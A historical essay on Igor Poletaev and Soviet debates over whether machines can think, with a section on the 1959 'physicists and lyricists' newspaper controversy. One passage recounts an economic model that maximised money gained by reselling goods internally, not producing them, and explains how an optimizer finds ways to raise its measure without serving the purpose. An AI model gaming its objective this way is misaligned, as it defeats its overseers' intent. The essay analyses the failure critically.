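# Igor Poletaev on machine thinking and the mechanization of intellectual work

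## Which mental work a machine can take over

Igor Poletaev, born in 1915, was a Soviet military engineer who wrote *Signal* (1958), the first original Russian book on cybernetics. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organizations, and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave it its name in 1948. Poletaev became famous across the Soviet Union in 1959 for a newspaper letter about art, but he had already spent years on the question of how machines could do human mental work.

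In the preface to *Signal*, Poletaev argued that "bold unification of heterogeneous phenomena by common concepts" did the public far more good than keeping to established approaches. A stoker, he wrote, can feed a boiler for years and have no idea of energy engineering as a whole. In the same way, an engineer can work every day on servo systems, the devices that keep a gun or an aerial pointed at its target, and never think about what these systems have in common with living things. Fet (2014), in *Хрестоматия по истории информатики*, a Russian reader on the history of computing, quotes only these lines from the book, so the rest of the argument has to come from people who knew Poletaev and from his own papers of the following years.

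Accounts by Poletaev's contemporaries are of only limited help. M. G. Gaaze-Rapoport, a colleague at Poletaev's military research institute, remembered a 1954 talk in which Poletaev presented roughly the ideas of his later book, *Signal*. The audience applauded, which hardly ever happened at that seminar. The mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, who led the campaign to get cybernetics accepted as a science in the Soviet Union, read an outline of the book in 1955 and recommended it to the publisher in a letter that Fet reprints. Lyapunov noted that Poletaev disagreed with foreign authors on several points, in particular on how machines relate to organisms, and he thought Poletaev's view was better. Unfortunately, he did not write down what that view was, and a theory of machine thinking would depend on how machines relate to organisms.

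### A weak signal and a large effect

Poletaev's idea of control is documented more clearly, though in a later source. The mathematical biologist V. A. Ratner compared it with Lyapunov's in his memoir *Игорь Андреевич Полетаев* (1998). Ratner recalled that Lyapunov defined a control system so broadly that the definition included a stone lying in the road. Poletaev approached the problem as a physicist would, looking for what distinguishes control from every other physical interaction. He concluded that in an act of control, a weak signal causes much larger physical consequences. Where that happens, he argued, an engineer learns more from a description in terms of information than from one in terms of matter and energy.

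When a finger on a switch starts a pump, the finger's energy explains nothing about the water. All that matters is which of two positions the switch is in. A shout can also set off an avalanche, but nobody would call the shout control. In Ratner's version, Poletaev excluded such cases by singling out systems in which talk of control solves the main problems of how they are built and how they work. Treating the shout as a message solves no such problem for an avalanche. This condition makes "control" depend partly on what is useful to the person describing the system. Lyapunov never accepted this definition, and Ratner eventually taught both definitions to his students as complementary.

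Poletaev set out this account at length in 1970, in a collection of his laboratory's papers, twelve years after *Signal*. The earlier book's title is weak evidence that he already had the idea when he wrote it.

If control works this way, a controller needs to produce the right signal at the right moment, but it does not need strength. A nerve, an officer or an electronic circuit might each do this. Much paid mental work is of this kind. Dispatchers, gun-layers and planners all handle small signals that direct large effects. This leaves open how a circuit could come to pick the right signal.

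### Mental work with written rules

Anatoly Kitov, another military engineer in Lyapunov's circle, had answered this question two years before *Signal* in *Неарифметические применения электронных цифровых машин* (Kitov, 1956), a textbook chapter on what computers can do besides arithmetic. Kitov noted that people who calculate follow algorithms, unambiguous rules that fix what to do in each case and in what order. But machines are not limited to numbers, he argued, and can do any work for which somebody has an algorithm or at least knows how to find one. He grouped all such work together as the formal kinds of mental labor and gave solving problems in formal logic as the classic case. He contrasted this work with writing literature and composing music, where inspiration and intuition play the decisive part.

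The boundary between the two shifts over time. Kitov reported that researchers were already looking for rules in railway and air timetabling, production and supply planning, and factory management. Once they had clear rules, a machine could take over the work. Whether a job counts as "formal" therefore depends more on how much people know about it at the time than on the job itself, and Kitov's definition gives no reason why writing a poem could never become formal work.

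His main example was translation. In January 1954, linguists from Georgetown University and engineers from IBM showed a New York audience an IBM 701 computer translating Russian sentences into English. The machine had a dictionary of 250 words, each with three code numbers, and six rules of syntax. One sentence began with the Russian for "the magnitude of an angle". The dictionary gave two English words for the stem of the second noun, "coal" and "angle". The stem had the code 121, which made the machine check the second code of the next item. If that code was 221, the machine took the first English word, and if it was 222, the second. The next item was a case ending with the code 222, so the machine chose "angle". Another rule translated the ending as "of" and moved it in front of the noun. The full output was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."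 The program had about 2,400 instructions and took five to eight seconds per sentence.

Somebody had worked out in advance which word ending goes with which meaning and encoded this as a number. Kitov acknowledged that the linguistics was the hard part, and that given a dictionary and clear rules, writing the program was laborious but not difficult in principle.

Poletaev concluded too quickly from the experiments that practical machine translation was fully possible, starting with scientific and technical texts. The organizers of the New York demonstration had picked words with only one or two English equivalents each. He also repeated an estimate from the literature that about 100 translation rules would be enough for any Russian text, which now seems very optimistic.

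In the Soviet translation experiments on the BESM computer, the designers used a vocabulary of 952 English and 1,073 Russian words for mathematical texts. They divided a human translator's work into seven steps, from reading the sentence to the final editing. Kitov set the seventh step aside as literary work and claimed that rules could cover all the others. The line between formal and creative work thus fell within a single job, and a person was left to correct whatever the rules had missed.

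Kitov drew this border where most Soviet writers did. In *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023), Kirtchik found that countless Soviet writers contrasted creative acts with mechanical ones such as calculation. They included friends of cybernetics as well as Marxist philosophers who held that thought cannot be reduced to lower forms of matter. On this view, a computer was a tool that could reproduce existing patterns but not come up with a new idea. It is harder to tell whether Poletaev drew the line in the same place. The best evidence is a document he wrote in the summer of 1961.

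### Rules that nobody has written yet

In *Проект тематики Института кибернетики*, Lyapunov drafted research topics for the Institute of Cybernetics that the Academy of Sciences was then planning. One topic goes beyond anything in Kitov's definition. A person first divides a mental process into pieces small enough to survey. For each piece, people collect examples they have worked by hand, using their understanding of the content. The machine then analyzes the examples and builds strictly formal rules, of a type fixed beforehand, that do the same job as closely as possible. People don't have to know the rules in advance, as long as they can do the work and supply examples of it.

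Poletaev reviewed the draft on June 29, 1961. He had no objection to the whole, but he wanted the theory tied to practical ends and regrouped it under four large themes:

- optimal control of the national economy
- optimal control of the armed forces
- control processes in living nature
- new devices for transmitting and processing information

Under each theme, Poletaev listed the questions he wanted the institute to study. They included algorithms for applying labor and civil law, programs for medical diagnosis and treatment, automata that play strategic games, and self-organization and learning in control systems. Another entry covered what he called problems of the highest complexity, among them how to pose a problem and how to compose an algorithm from observed data. He listed even the posing of problems, which many scientists would call the creative part of their work, as something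 to be turned into algorithms and programmed.

The research plan shows what Poletaev thought worth attempting in 1961, but not what he expected to succeed. He wanted research on computers and humans working together, and on the "objective characteristics" of a person as a link in a control system. Treating a person and a computer as links in one system is consistent with the functional criterion, by which thinking depends on organization and not on material, but it does not commit him to that view. In the review, he did not ask whether a machine that learns also thinks, or mention machine-made art. He did include "aesthetic education" in the list for the economy, next to the planning of staff training, but only as a subject for study.

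### The model that stopped producing

Poletaev had already worked on turning mental work into rules in his day job. After the war he developed radar systems, which had to distinguish a moving aircraft from the stationary clutter it had laid down. His son A. I. Poletaev, in a 1998 memoir, described this as a kind of recognition problem. The solution uses the Doppler effect. An echo from a moving object returns at a shifted frequency, so the equipment can sort targets by frequency without a person having to recognize what an aircraft looks like. In the mid-1950s Igor Poletaev began working on the use of computers for air defense. He used linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources when all the constraints are linear. The "clients" to be served were a mass of aircraft.

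A publisher then commissioned Poletaev to write a book called "Military Cybernetics". He drew up a detailed plan and signed the contract, but then withdrew from it. His son remembered his explanation: "What can be written is uninteresting, and what is needed is forbidden."

Poletaev's son thought his father's interest was by then moving from purely technical problems to larger systems, above all economic ones. With colleagues, Poletaev built models of an economy and ran them on the weak computers of the time. Lyapunov and his co-author S. V. Yablonsky called this sort of work a cybernetic experiment, in which the researcher replaces a control system with a model of it and watches how the model behaves. Some of Poletaev's models fell into oscillation. One produced goods for several cycles, then unexpectedly switched to reselling them within itself. Poletaev and his colleagues had given it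 resources, activities for processing them, and prices for the products, but had not thought to limit or regulate the prices. They were delighted with the result, which Gaaze-Rapoport described as the model starting to "bluff".

The son gives no equations, but a toy version shows how such a switch can happen. Suppose that in each cycle the model picks whichever of two actions gains more money. It can make one new good, which sells at price *p* and uses materials worth half that, for a gain of 0.5*p*. Or it can pass its whole stock of *k* goods from one of its own branches to another at a 10% markup, for a gain of 0.1*kp*. At first there is little stock, so the model produces. With five goods the two options are equal. With six, resale gains 0.6*p* against 0.5*p*, and the model stops producing. Resale also raises the price by a tenth, but it remains the better option because the cost of materials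 and the gain from production rise by a tenth too. The total in the accounts now grows every cycle while the number of goods stays at six. A price ceiling would end this, as would a rule that only sales to final users count.

The program broke no rules. The authors wanted an economy that makes things, and they chose money gained as their measure because it rose when things were made in every case they had in mind. But a program that searches for the largest value of a measure can also reach cases its authors did not have in mind. If its range includes a case where the measure rises without serving the purpose, the program will sooner or later find it, and a more thorough search makes this more likely. A human manager given the same instructions might also find the trick, but he would know it was a trick because he knows what a factory is for. The program lacked this knowledge because nobody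 had thought it needed writing down.

This exposes a gap in Kitov's definition. To hand over a piece of mental work, people need both rules for doing it and a correct statement of what counts as having done it. In translation, the need for that statement is easy to miss because an editor reads the output and can recognize bad English, but no one plays that role for a machine that runs an economy.

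A kinder reading is that the model would have been a disaster as a controller but was a success as an experiment, because it showed, before anyone had built anything, that an economy with free-floating internal prices may drift into speculation. Two entries in Poletaev's 1961 review fit this lesson closely. In them he asked for research on how prices form and for ways to derive the criteria by which industries, districts and enterprises are judged from one general criterion for the whole system. Whether the model prompted these entries is unknown, since the son does not date the experiment.

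After moving to Novosibirsk in the autumn of 1961, Poletaev built a modeling method around limits. He took the idea from the nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig, who treated the resources a system uses as factors that limit it. Poletaev extended this to the capacity of a system's parts, so that a slow workshop or a sluggish enzyme could also be the limiting factor. At any given time, a modeler can keep the few equations that contain the current bottleneck and drop most of the others. Ratner and his colleagues later used the approach on genes, concluding that in a chain of enzymes, selection acts mainly on the slowest one. The runaway model had lacked such a limit on its trading, but this may be a coincidence, as neither memoir connects the two.

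### The general's question

Between 1959 and 1961, while this work was going on, Poletaev, Kitov, N. P. Buslenko, L. A. Lyusternik and others proposed a network of large computers that would run the economy in peacetime and control the army in case of war. They sent the Ministry of Defense a paper with the reasons, the aims, a short plan and a list of people who could start. According to the son, they did no lobbying beforehand because they thought the need was obvious. He believed they had judged the scale of the project correctly but were not at all ready for the bureaucracy.

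The proposal failed at the army's Main Political Directorate. In a family memoir published almost forty years later, the son describes a group of young colonels bringing their report to a general in a huge office. The general grimaced and tossed it aside. "And where in this machine of yours is the leading role of the Party?" he asked, and the colonels had no answer. The son does not name the general or claim to have been in the room, so the wording may well have improved with retelling.

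He tells the story as a joke on the general, but the question of where the Party is in the machine was probably better than the man who asked it knew. Poletaev's plan for the institute called for local criteria derived from a general criterion "set for the system as a whole", but did not specify who would set it. In the Soviet Union the Party set it, so asking where the Party is in the machine means asking where the aims come from and who can correct them. Poletaev had seen what happens when an economic model's aims leave something out. This does not make the refusal wise. As far as the story goes, the general wanted to protect an institution and showed no interest in the engineering.

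The army did start to build automated control systems after a new generation of commanders took over, fifteen years late by the son's estimate. The army had called up all the colonels in the summer of 1941, so by the summer of 1961 they had served twenty years and could leave, and the leading ones soon did rather than wait. Others pursued the civilian half of the idea. The editors of *Soviet Cybernetics*, an English translation of an article by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov, point out that the "big computer" idea predated the better-known network plan of Viktor Glushkov, the leader of Ukrainian cybernetics. Kirtchik notes that Glushkov's system also never came about in the form he intended.

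Poletaev was enthusiastic about mechanization, but he also loved Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers take over human labor and then destroy humanity. The word "robot" comes from this play. According to his son's memoir, Poletaev learned Czech in the 1950s solely to read it in the original. He considered it in many ways prophetic, though his son did not record which ways he meant.

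## Whether a machine can think: Kolmogorov, his critics and Poletaev

In 1954, while Soviet journals still treated cybernetics as a pseudoscience, a seminar at the Academy of Sciences' Energy Institute discussed whether a real machine could ever think and have wishes of its own, as Čapek's robots do. On June 24, Lyapunov lectured there on using computers for logical tasks. The members discussed the lecture on November 29, and most of the transcript survives.

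### The lathe and the newborn

Lyapunov argued that a computer thinks no more than a lathe does. A lathe also does the work of many people, and nobody says that it replaces their brains. If a computer produces something sensible, he held, a person has already solved the problem in principle and written the solution as a program, and the computer adds only speed. His example was the elevators of Moscow University. The designers give each button one binary digit, 1 if somebody has pressed it and 0 if not. A program works out which circuits close for a given pattern of digits, and the computer runs through every pattern to check whether any would cause an accident.

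Lyapunov then overstated what a machine can do. He said that once people have expressed a science as axioms, a program can find out whether a statement follows from them, contradicts them or is independent of them. His example was elementary geometry, for which such a program is possible. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no such program can exist for axioms in general, even when there are complete rules for what counts as a proof.

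Mikhail Kartsev, a computer designer, rejected the comparison of computers with lathes. An excavator may replace 12,000 diggers, he said, but it replaces manual work, whereas calculating is mental work on abstract numbers. He thought engineers had good reason to speak of a computer's "memory" rather than its "storehouse", the word E. A. Meerovich had just proposed to avoid the comparison with the brain. Kartsev also wanted to redraw the border between creative and mechanical work. He argued that someone sitting at a desk, deep in thought, may be doing purely mechanical work, and that a machine can take over wherever a person handles a finite number of concepts by definite laws. This criterion is close to the definition Kitov published two years later. Kartsev expected good machine translation one day, but he was sure that a machine would never write a novel.

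The engineer N. N. Lenov used chess to argue that machines could not replace the brain even in principle. A simple program that looked three moves ahead and added up the values of the pieces needed 16 minutes per move and played terribly. Kartsev answered that Lenov had confused what the machines of the day could do with what machines can do in principle. Chess programs have since beaten human players and proved Kartsev right.

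Meerovich asked Lyapunov what he meant by the "creative act" he denied to machines, and whether multiplying 27 by 7 counted as one. Lyapunov replied with the example of Albert Michelson's experiment on the speed of light, whose result classical physics could not explain. He could imagine a machine comparing optics with mechanics and concluding that the result did not fit, but he could not imagine it creating something fundamentally new. This was a weak argument, since it rested on what he could imagine. He also took back most of the lathe comparison, saying he had meant only that computers threaten materialism no more than lathes do.

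In the surviving transcript, only one speaker said outright that a machine might think. He was Murzin, apparently a lieutenant colonel, whom the editors could not identify. He complained that everyone else wanted a border between people and machines, and said that this border moves. He agreed that nobody would get a thinking machine by writing out a program of thought in advance, but he had in mind a machine that develops. A newborn has a well-developed brain that has not yet formed its associations, he argued, and a complex enough machine with sense organs might form its own chains of reflexes in the same way.

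Someone in the audience called out that Engels had believed people could build a human brain. The philosopher N. F. Ovchinnikov, who had defended cybernetics earlier in the meeting, disagreed. He said that, according to Engels, even a mechanism that reproduced every process in the brain would not capture the whole essence of thought, which only the history of thinking in society can reveal. The chairman then closed the debate.

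### Kolmogorov's "if"

Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its axioms, eventually adopted a view similar to Murzin's, but he was more guarded in 1958. In an encyclopedia article on cybernetics, he wrote that machines could in principle take over any strictly limited and formally described area of mental activity. He did not think any single operation of the brain was too subtle for them. In his view, machines differed from people in that they carried out auxiliary operations, while people set the aims.

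In 1961 he went further in "Automata and Life", a lecture for mathematicians at Moscow University, which later opened the collection *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, 1968). The printed text is a popular version by his colleague N. G. Rychkova. Kolmogorov vouched for its essentials but warned that some of the wording, and so some of the nuances, were hers. He added five theses of his own, which are the safest guide to his views.

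Engels had defined life as a form of existence of protein bodies. Kolmogorov thought this definition had worked well while people knew only life on Earth, but they might encounter something else in space. He saw no reason why a highly organized being could not look like a film of mold spread over rocks. A general definition would have to depend on what a system does, not on its material. As an example of this functional criterion, he counted as thinking any material system with which one can sensibly discuss problems of modern science or literature. He concluded that if people define life and thought this way, they must admit that they can in principle create living and thinking beings.

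The conclusion depends on that "if". Someone who believes that thought requires living tissue, or a childhood among people, can reject the criterion without finding any mistake in the rest of the argument. Kolmogorov's best argument for accepting it was that if science can never define will, thought and emotion from the outside, it has no defense against the solipsist, who doubts that other people have minds.

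Kolmogorov also dealt with several objections. Mathematicians knew that every sufficiently rich formal system contains meaningful questions it cannot answer. Some of them inferred that a machine can only develop the system, and that only people can find the answers. Kolmogorov replied that this assumes a person who can answer any question, and that people cannot think either by that standard. He joked that humanity would have to settle the stars and hand its calculations down from generation to generation to meet the standard.

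Others pointed out that computers work in separate steps, while a skier's path down a slalom course is smooth. Kolmogorov suspected that the brain produces the smooth path with step-by-step machinery. The ten billion nerve cells of the cortex did not worry him much either, because conscious thought handles little information. He claimed, without giving measurements, that a slalom racer processes more information in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of hard thinking.

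Kolmogorov did see a limit in the number of cases a machine has to try. Three two-way switches have 2³ = 8 positions. A lamp can be on or off in each position, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to wire it, few enough for a patient reader to list. Five switches have 32 positions and allow 2³², or more than four billion, wirings. Kolmogorov therefore called 3 a "small" number for a person, and 10 a small number for a machine. By the switch test 10 is far too high, since ten switches allow 2¹⁰²⁴ wirings, a number with 309 digits. But this error strengthens his point, because it shows how soon even a faster machine would have too many cases to try. Problems that really require trying something like 10¹⁰⁰ cases will stay out of reach of any technology. It therefore matters which problems have a shortcut, and Lenov's chess program was so bad because it lacked one.

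Kolmogorov had changed his mind about aims, unless in 1958 he had meant only the machines of the day. Evolution produces creatures that act purposefully although nobody set them a purpose, so he argued that a science of control has to explain how purposes arise instead of taking them as given. He now saw no sound materialist argument that machines could not, in principle, set their own tasks.

He was much less hopeful about practice. Cybernetics had studied conditioned reflexes and formal logic, but almost nothing between them. In a summary of the lecture, he compared formal reasoning to an auxiliary calculating device that a modern mind switches on when needed, and wrote that the cybernetic study of the rest had not yet begun. He found machine-composed music primitive. But he did not think a full explanation would diminish art. He noted that a poem of 400 letters carries only about a thousand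 bits, yet can hold a whole world of feeling, and that with some 10¹⁰⁰ possible Russian poems of that length, there is plenty of room for a poet to be unique.

### Human rules and human society

The foreword by Berg and colleagues, a few pages before the lecture, contradicts it. They wrote that machines do intellectual work only because people have built them for a purpose and put that purpose into a program. They held that this would remain true even if a machine wrote its own program, found a better method than the one it started with, or built improved copies of itself. It is hard to think of any machine that could be evidence against this claim, which makes it closer to a definition than a finding. They allowed that science might one day grow artificial organisms with a mental life, but thought nobody should call them machines. Kolmogorov had already dismissed this move as using a forced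 definition to avoid an interesting question.

The narrower claim that machines can do only work people have already reduced to rules can be tested, and it fails. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported that month in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had no rules for finding the proof, only for checking it. The models had picked up their methods in training, which is closer to Murzin's newborn than to Lyapunov's lathe. But people posed the conjecture, so the proof does not show a machine setting its own aims, and no theorem can settle whether producing one is enough to count as thinking.

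The philosophers had another objection, which the proofs do not address. In 1966 Evald Ilyenkov, an unorthodox Marxist who disagreed with Kolmogorov, argued that intelligence grows out of the shared activity of many generations, not out of the individual brain. According to Kirtchik, he thought Western engineers had mistaken a relation between people, mediated by machines, for a relation between man and machine. Ilyenkov may well be right about how human beings came to think, but it does not follow that there is no other way. Nor is a machine that learns from what people have written obviously cut off from society.

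Anatoly Dneprov, an engineer who wrote science fiction, argued against machine thought in his 1961 story "Game". In it, 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium spend hours passing zeros and ones to each other by fixed rules, then learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. The organizer concludes that since none of them knew they were translating, a computer that translates does not think either. Kirtchik notes that the story closely resembles the "Chinese room", which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980.

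Kolmogorov did not mention the story, but one of his theses can be used to answer it. He held that a system of very many parts, each doing only arithmetic, can have properties that none of the parts has. A person can know Portuguese, for example, although none of their nerve cells does. This does not prove that the stadium understood the sentence, but it does mean that asking the mathematicians was the wrong way to find out.

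### Bees and spare tubes

The most direct exchange took place in a philosophy journal, a year before the lecture. The philosopher M. N. Andryushchenko had argued that a machine cannot think because it has no aims, needs or criteria of its own, and because consciousness belongs only to highly organized living matter. The second reason applies the irreducibility thesis, the Marxist doctrine that higher forms of matter do not reduce to lower ones. In *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, an English translation of the exchange, Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in (1961) accepted the doctrine but used it to argue against him. They asked why, if life arose from lifeless matter as its organization grew more complex, without being "reduced" to it, something like thought could not arise in a complex machine. Consciousness did develop from life on Earth, but they wrote that assuming it can develop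 in no other way treats the Earth as the center of the universe, a habit Engels had mocked.

They also described how a machine might get a goal. It would have artificial sense organs, a store of human knowledge, and a general algorithm with some built-in criterion, such as preserving the machine's own structure. From these it would construct programs for its behavior and pick the best. The machine would set a goal by choosing a program and pursue that goal by running the program.

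Andryushchenko replied that a model is not the thing it models. An animal avoids an obstacle because hitting it hurts, and its reflexes keep it alive. A cybernetic toy may avoid the same obstacle, but its designer could have made it run into the obstacle forever, and this would not harm the toy. Andryushchenko also argued that good results don't prove that something thinks. Bees build cells that use the least wax for the most space, a problem mathematicians solved only in the nineteenth century, but nobody concludes from this that bees think.

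The toy is a good example, and Borshchev and colleagues answered it only in part. Their machine would have a reason to avoid the obstacle, but people would have supplied that reason, though evolution likewise supplied the animal's. Andryushchenko also argued that only organisms have real needs, because an organism dies when cut off from its surroundings, whereas a computer keeps best when nobody touches it. This argument is weaker, since a dry seed can also lie for years with almost no exchange with its surroundings, and a machine that had to find its own power would stop working if it were cut off.

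Andryushchenko's final position was not very far from Kolmogorov's. Andryushchenko called it indisputable that a machine might have a quality "analogous" to consciousness, but refused to call this quality thinking. In Andryushchenko's view, people could create real thinking only through organic chemistry. The example of the bees was a fair warning against judging by a single result, but holding a conversation about science or literature, which was Kolmogorov's test, is much more demanding than building a honeycomb.

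### From thinking to control

Soviet researchers never settled the question, and Kirtchik's history describes how they worked around it. In her account, the view of the computer as a mere tool prevailed among cyberneticians as well as philosophers. This fits the 1954 transcript, where the engineers were as keen as anyone to draw a line between machines and human thought, but it fits Borshchev and colleagues less well. Kolmogorov belongs partly on each side, since the machine he actually wanted would read a mathematician's rough sketches and fill in what was missing.

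When "artificial intelligence" became an official field in the 1970s, it mostly meant control. Its organizer, the retired air force general Germogen Pospelov, told the Academy in 1986 that artificial intelligence in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist". He said this while asking for a council to promote the field, and he got one the next year. His group wanted computers to help run oil fields and eventually the whole economy, tasks too messy to formalize completely. Dmitry Pospelov, no relation, supplied much of the theory under the name "situational management".

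Members of the research program therefore often did not count the chess program Kaissa as artificial intelligence, even though it became world computer chess champion, because it searched through combinations and did not imitate a human player. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion, tried to model a master's thinking as a three-level control system. His project was much closer to the official idea of an intelligent machine, although it never produced a competitive player. In 1979 he suggested using it to plan repairs at power stations.

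Poletaev had been working on control since the 1950s and did not need to give up on thinking machines to take up the subject. It is harder to say what he believed about them. In the 1960 exchange, Andryushchenko also attacked *Signal* by name. According to Andryushchenko, Poletaev had compared an organism's exchange of matter with its surroundings to a machine replacing its own failed units and electronic tubes, which he said was possible in theory. Andryushchenko found this frivolous, because an organism chemically transforms what it takes in.

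If the summary is fair, Poletaev looked at what metabolism achieves and set aside the material, as Kolmogorov would do with thought three years after *Signal*. But it is an opponent's summary of a single comparison, and it concerns life. A person can believe that a machine might maintain itself as an organism does and still deny that it thinks. Ukraintsev (1963), in *The Concepts of Reflection and Information in Cybernetics*, cited the book in a friendlier way, for the point that information can concern events that have not happened yet, but that point isn't about thinking either.

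In the lines quoted from his preface, Poletaev asks for common concepts for machines and living things, which puts him close to Kolmogorov in method. He does not say there whether a machine can think. There is no record of the two men arguing about the question. Kolmogorov's lecture names Turing and two science fiction writers, Stanisław Lem and Ivan Yefremov, but not Poletaev.

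## Creativity and the 1959 newspaper debate

In 1959 a short letter about art made "engineer Poletaev" famous across the Soviet Union. It appeared in *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, the daily newspaper of the Communist youth league, and was a response to a September 2 article by the writer Ilya Ehrenburg. A student called Nina had complained to Ehrenburg that Yuri, the engineer she loved, avoided concerts and exhibitions and laughed at her enthusiasm for them.

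Ehrenburg took Nina's side. Voloshinov and Ignatova (2015), in *Проблема «двух культур»*, a history of the debate, quote his argument that art provides a kind of knowledge that science does not. He wrote that neither sociologists nor psychologists can explain a person's inner world as an artist can. He wanted artists to keep pace with scientists and not to settle for being clerks or decorators. He also claimed that a person's spiritual side depends largely on how they spend their free time. Costanzo (2006), in *The 1959 Liriki-Fiziki Debate*, points out that this claim caused no outrage, although Soviet citizens had long been urged to work and make personal sacrifices. The newspaper's editors welcomed Ehrenburg's ideas as a way to start a public discussion.

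### "In Defense of Yuri"

Poletaev replied that "we live by the creativity of reason, not of feeling", and by the poetry of ideas. He wrote that the age demanded the whole person and left no time to exclaim "ah, Bach! ah, Blok!" In his view, Bach and the Symbolist poet Alexander Blok had become outdated and now belonged to leisure and entertainment. He argued that poets had less and less hold on people's souls, while science and technology offered the most fascinating fairy tales. Art was retreating into the background, he wrote, and he regretted this "together with Ehrenburg".

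Poletaev's answer to Ehrenburg is incomplete. Ehrenburg had said that artists know something scientists cannot find out. Poletaev answered that people were learning less from poets, but poets could still have something to teach even if fewer people learned from them. His argument about the fairy tales was stronger. If science can fill a person with wonder, Yuri's inner life need not be poor just because he stays away from concerts.

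Poletaev presented the decline of poetry as a fact, "whether we want it or not". But Ratner, who later worked near him in Novosibirsk, wrote that poetry was highly regarded at the time, that singer-poets filled the halls of universities and research institutes, and that many physicists were devoted readers of the new poets.

Poletaev was not typical of the "we" in his letter, who had no time for Bach. According to his son's memoir, he had perfect pitch, taught himself the violin and the flute, and owned a huge collection of classical recordings. He painted and drew from childhood until his last days, and he owned Dante and Japanese tanka in the original languages.

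Poletaev's letter appeared in October 1959, though other replies to Ehrenburg's article may have appeared in September. Voloshinov and Ignatova date the first readers' replies to September 11 and marvel that they came only nine days after the article, but their own reference list dates Poletaev's letter to October 11. Ignatova (2015), in *«Физики» и «лирики»*, gives the issue numbers as 206 for Ehrenburg and 240 for Poletaev, and a newspaper published six days a week would have reached number 240 on October 11. That date was also a Sunday, the day on which Poletaev remembered his letter appearing, whereas September 11 was a Friday.

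### A refrigerator and a free evening

Poletaev told the story of the letter near the end of his life, in a fragment for an unfinished book of "truthful" anecdotes that he wanted to call *Engineer Poletaev and Other Great People*. His son published the fragment in 1998, with a warning that documents are a better guide to this debate than memories, because everyone interprets so freely when remembering it.

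In Poletaev's account, the 1959 newspaper debate began when a colleague showed him an article about a "miracle" at a factory, where the radiator of a new refrigerator gave off more energy as heat than the machine drew from the mains. The journalist announced an efficiency of over 100% and promised Soviet industry free energy. Poletaev knew there was no miracle. A refrigerator uses electricity to move heat from the inside to the radiator, so the radiator gives off both the electrical energy and the heat that was moved. If the machine draws one unit of electricity and takes two units of heat from the inside, the radiator gives off three units without creating any energy.

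For an ideal machine, thermodynamics limits the ratio of heat given off to electricity used to *T*ₕ/(*T*ₕ − *T*ᶜ), where *T*ₕ is the temperature of the radiator and *T*ᶜ is the temperature inside, both measured from absolute zero. With a radiator at 300 kelvins (27 °C) and an inside at 270 (−3 °C), the limit is 300/30 = 10. Real refrigerators have much lower ratios, but a ratio above one is ordinary.

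On the trolleybus home, Poletaev read the rest of the paper out of boredom, including Ehrenburg's article. He was amazed that anyone could print such a thing. He eventually decided that Ehrenburg was probably sly rather than foolish, and was trying to prop up the failing authority of writers and philosophers.

That evening Poletaev's wife and children were out, and he had the family's only room to himself. He typed a letter about the refrigerator and, since it was still early, another half page about Yuri. On a third sheet he explained that he was serious about the refrigerator, but that his remarks on Ehrenburg were incidental, since the matter did not concern him. He signed as an engineer. The editors sent a postcard thanking him and saying they might use the part about Ehrenburg.

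Poletaev placed the evening in October, but he also said that the letter was published about two weeks after he wrote it. It appeared on October 11, so he must have written it in September. He remembered finding both articles in one issue, but that issue would have been several weeks old by then. He admitted that he had forgotten the date and that someone had stolen his copy.

Poletaev had kept his draft and could say what the editors changed. They shortened his title, "A Few Words in Defense of Yuri". He had written that reading the poems of "Blok and even Ehrenburg" would not put something right, and they cut "and even Ehrenburg". They also cut a remark that Ehrenburg had invented poor Yuri for the reader's instruction. By his account the other changes were small too, so the editors softened his insults but did not make him look like an enemy of art. Voloshinov and Ignatova report a legend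 that the poet Mikhail Svetlov had invented Poletaev, or at least written his letter, to liven up the argument. The draft and the memoir by Poletaev's son make that unlikely.

### Four to six

Poletaev learned on the Monday that the paper had printed his letter. For two or three days, he recalled, hardly anyone at his military research institute did any work. People argued in the corridors until they were hoarse and kept calling him out to defend himself. He estimated that opinion was split six to four against him.

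This result is surprising for an institute full of engineers, and it suggests that the division between "physicists" and "lyricists" did not follow profession closely. Evgeny Feinberg, a theoretical physicist who had worked on the Soviet atomic bomb, also became one of the subtlest defenders of the lyricists.

Poletaev noticed a different pattern. He wrote that his supporters were the capable people who argued calmly, while his opponents were mostly idlers who shouted and appealed to Tolstoy and Gorky. He was pleased, because he would have chosen his supporters' company anyway. His account deserves little weight, since he judged both sides during a quarrel about himself and wrote it down many years later.

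Poletaev also remembered that the newspaper then published only material favoring Ehrenburg. Some bias is likely, since Costanzo found that the editors embraced Ehrenburg's ideas. But Voloshinov and Ignatova mention an article titled "I'm with you, engineer Poletaev!" If *Komsomolskaya Pravda* printed it, as seems likely from the context, Poletaev exaggerated.

Two days after Poletaev's letter, the writers' newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published Boris Slutsky's poem "Physicists and Lyricists", which gave the two sides their names. In the English version in Scientific Russia's *13 октября 1959 года «Литературная газета» напечатала стихотворение Бориса Слуцкого*, physicists "are held in reverence" and lyricists are in the shade. Slutsky blamed the poets' own sugary iambs and weak wings, and said he found this more interesting than hurtful. Voloshinov and Ignatova treat the poem as a reply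 to Poletaev, but two days was very little time to write and publish one, so Slutsky may well have reached a similar conclusion independently.

The British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow had described the same split in May 1959 in his Cambridge lecture "The Two Cultures". Poletaev wrote that he heard of Snow's book only after the main debate and read it a year later. Ignatova sees a difference in tone between the two countries. Snow worried that scientists and literary people did not understand each other and left aside which culture mattered more, while the Soviet debaters went straight to that question.

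Ehrenburg closed the discussion in *Komsomolskaya Pravda* on December 24. He said he had never put art above science and agreed that nobody could now master every field. But he warned that "primitive utilitarianism", if people took it further, would lead them to reject science as well as art. This is a good argument against someone who values only what is useful, but it fits Poletaev less well because he had praised science for its poetry and its fairy tales.

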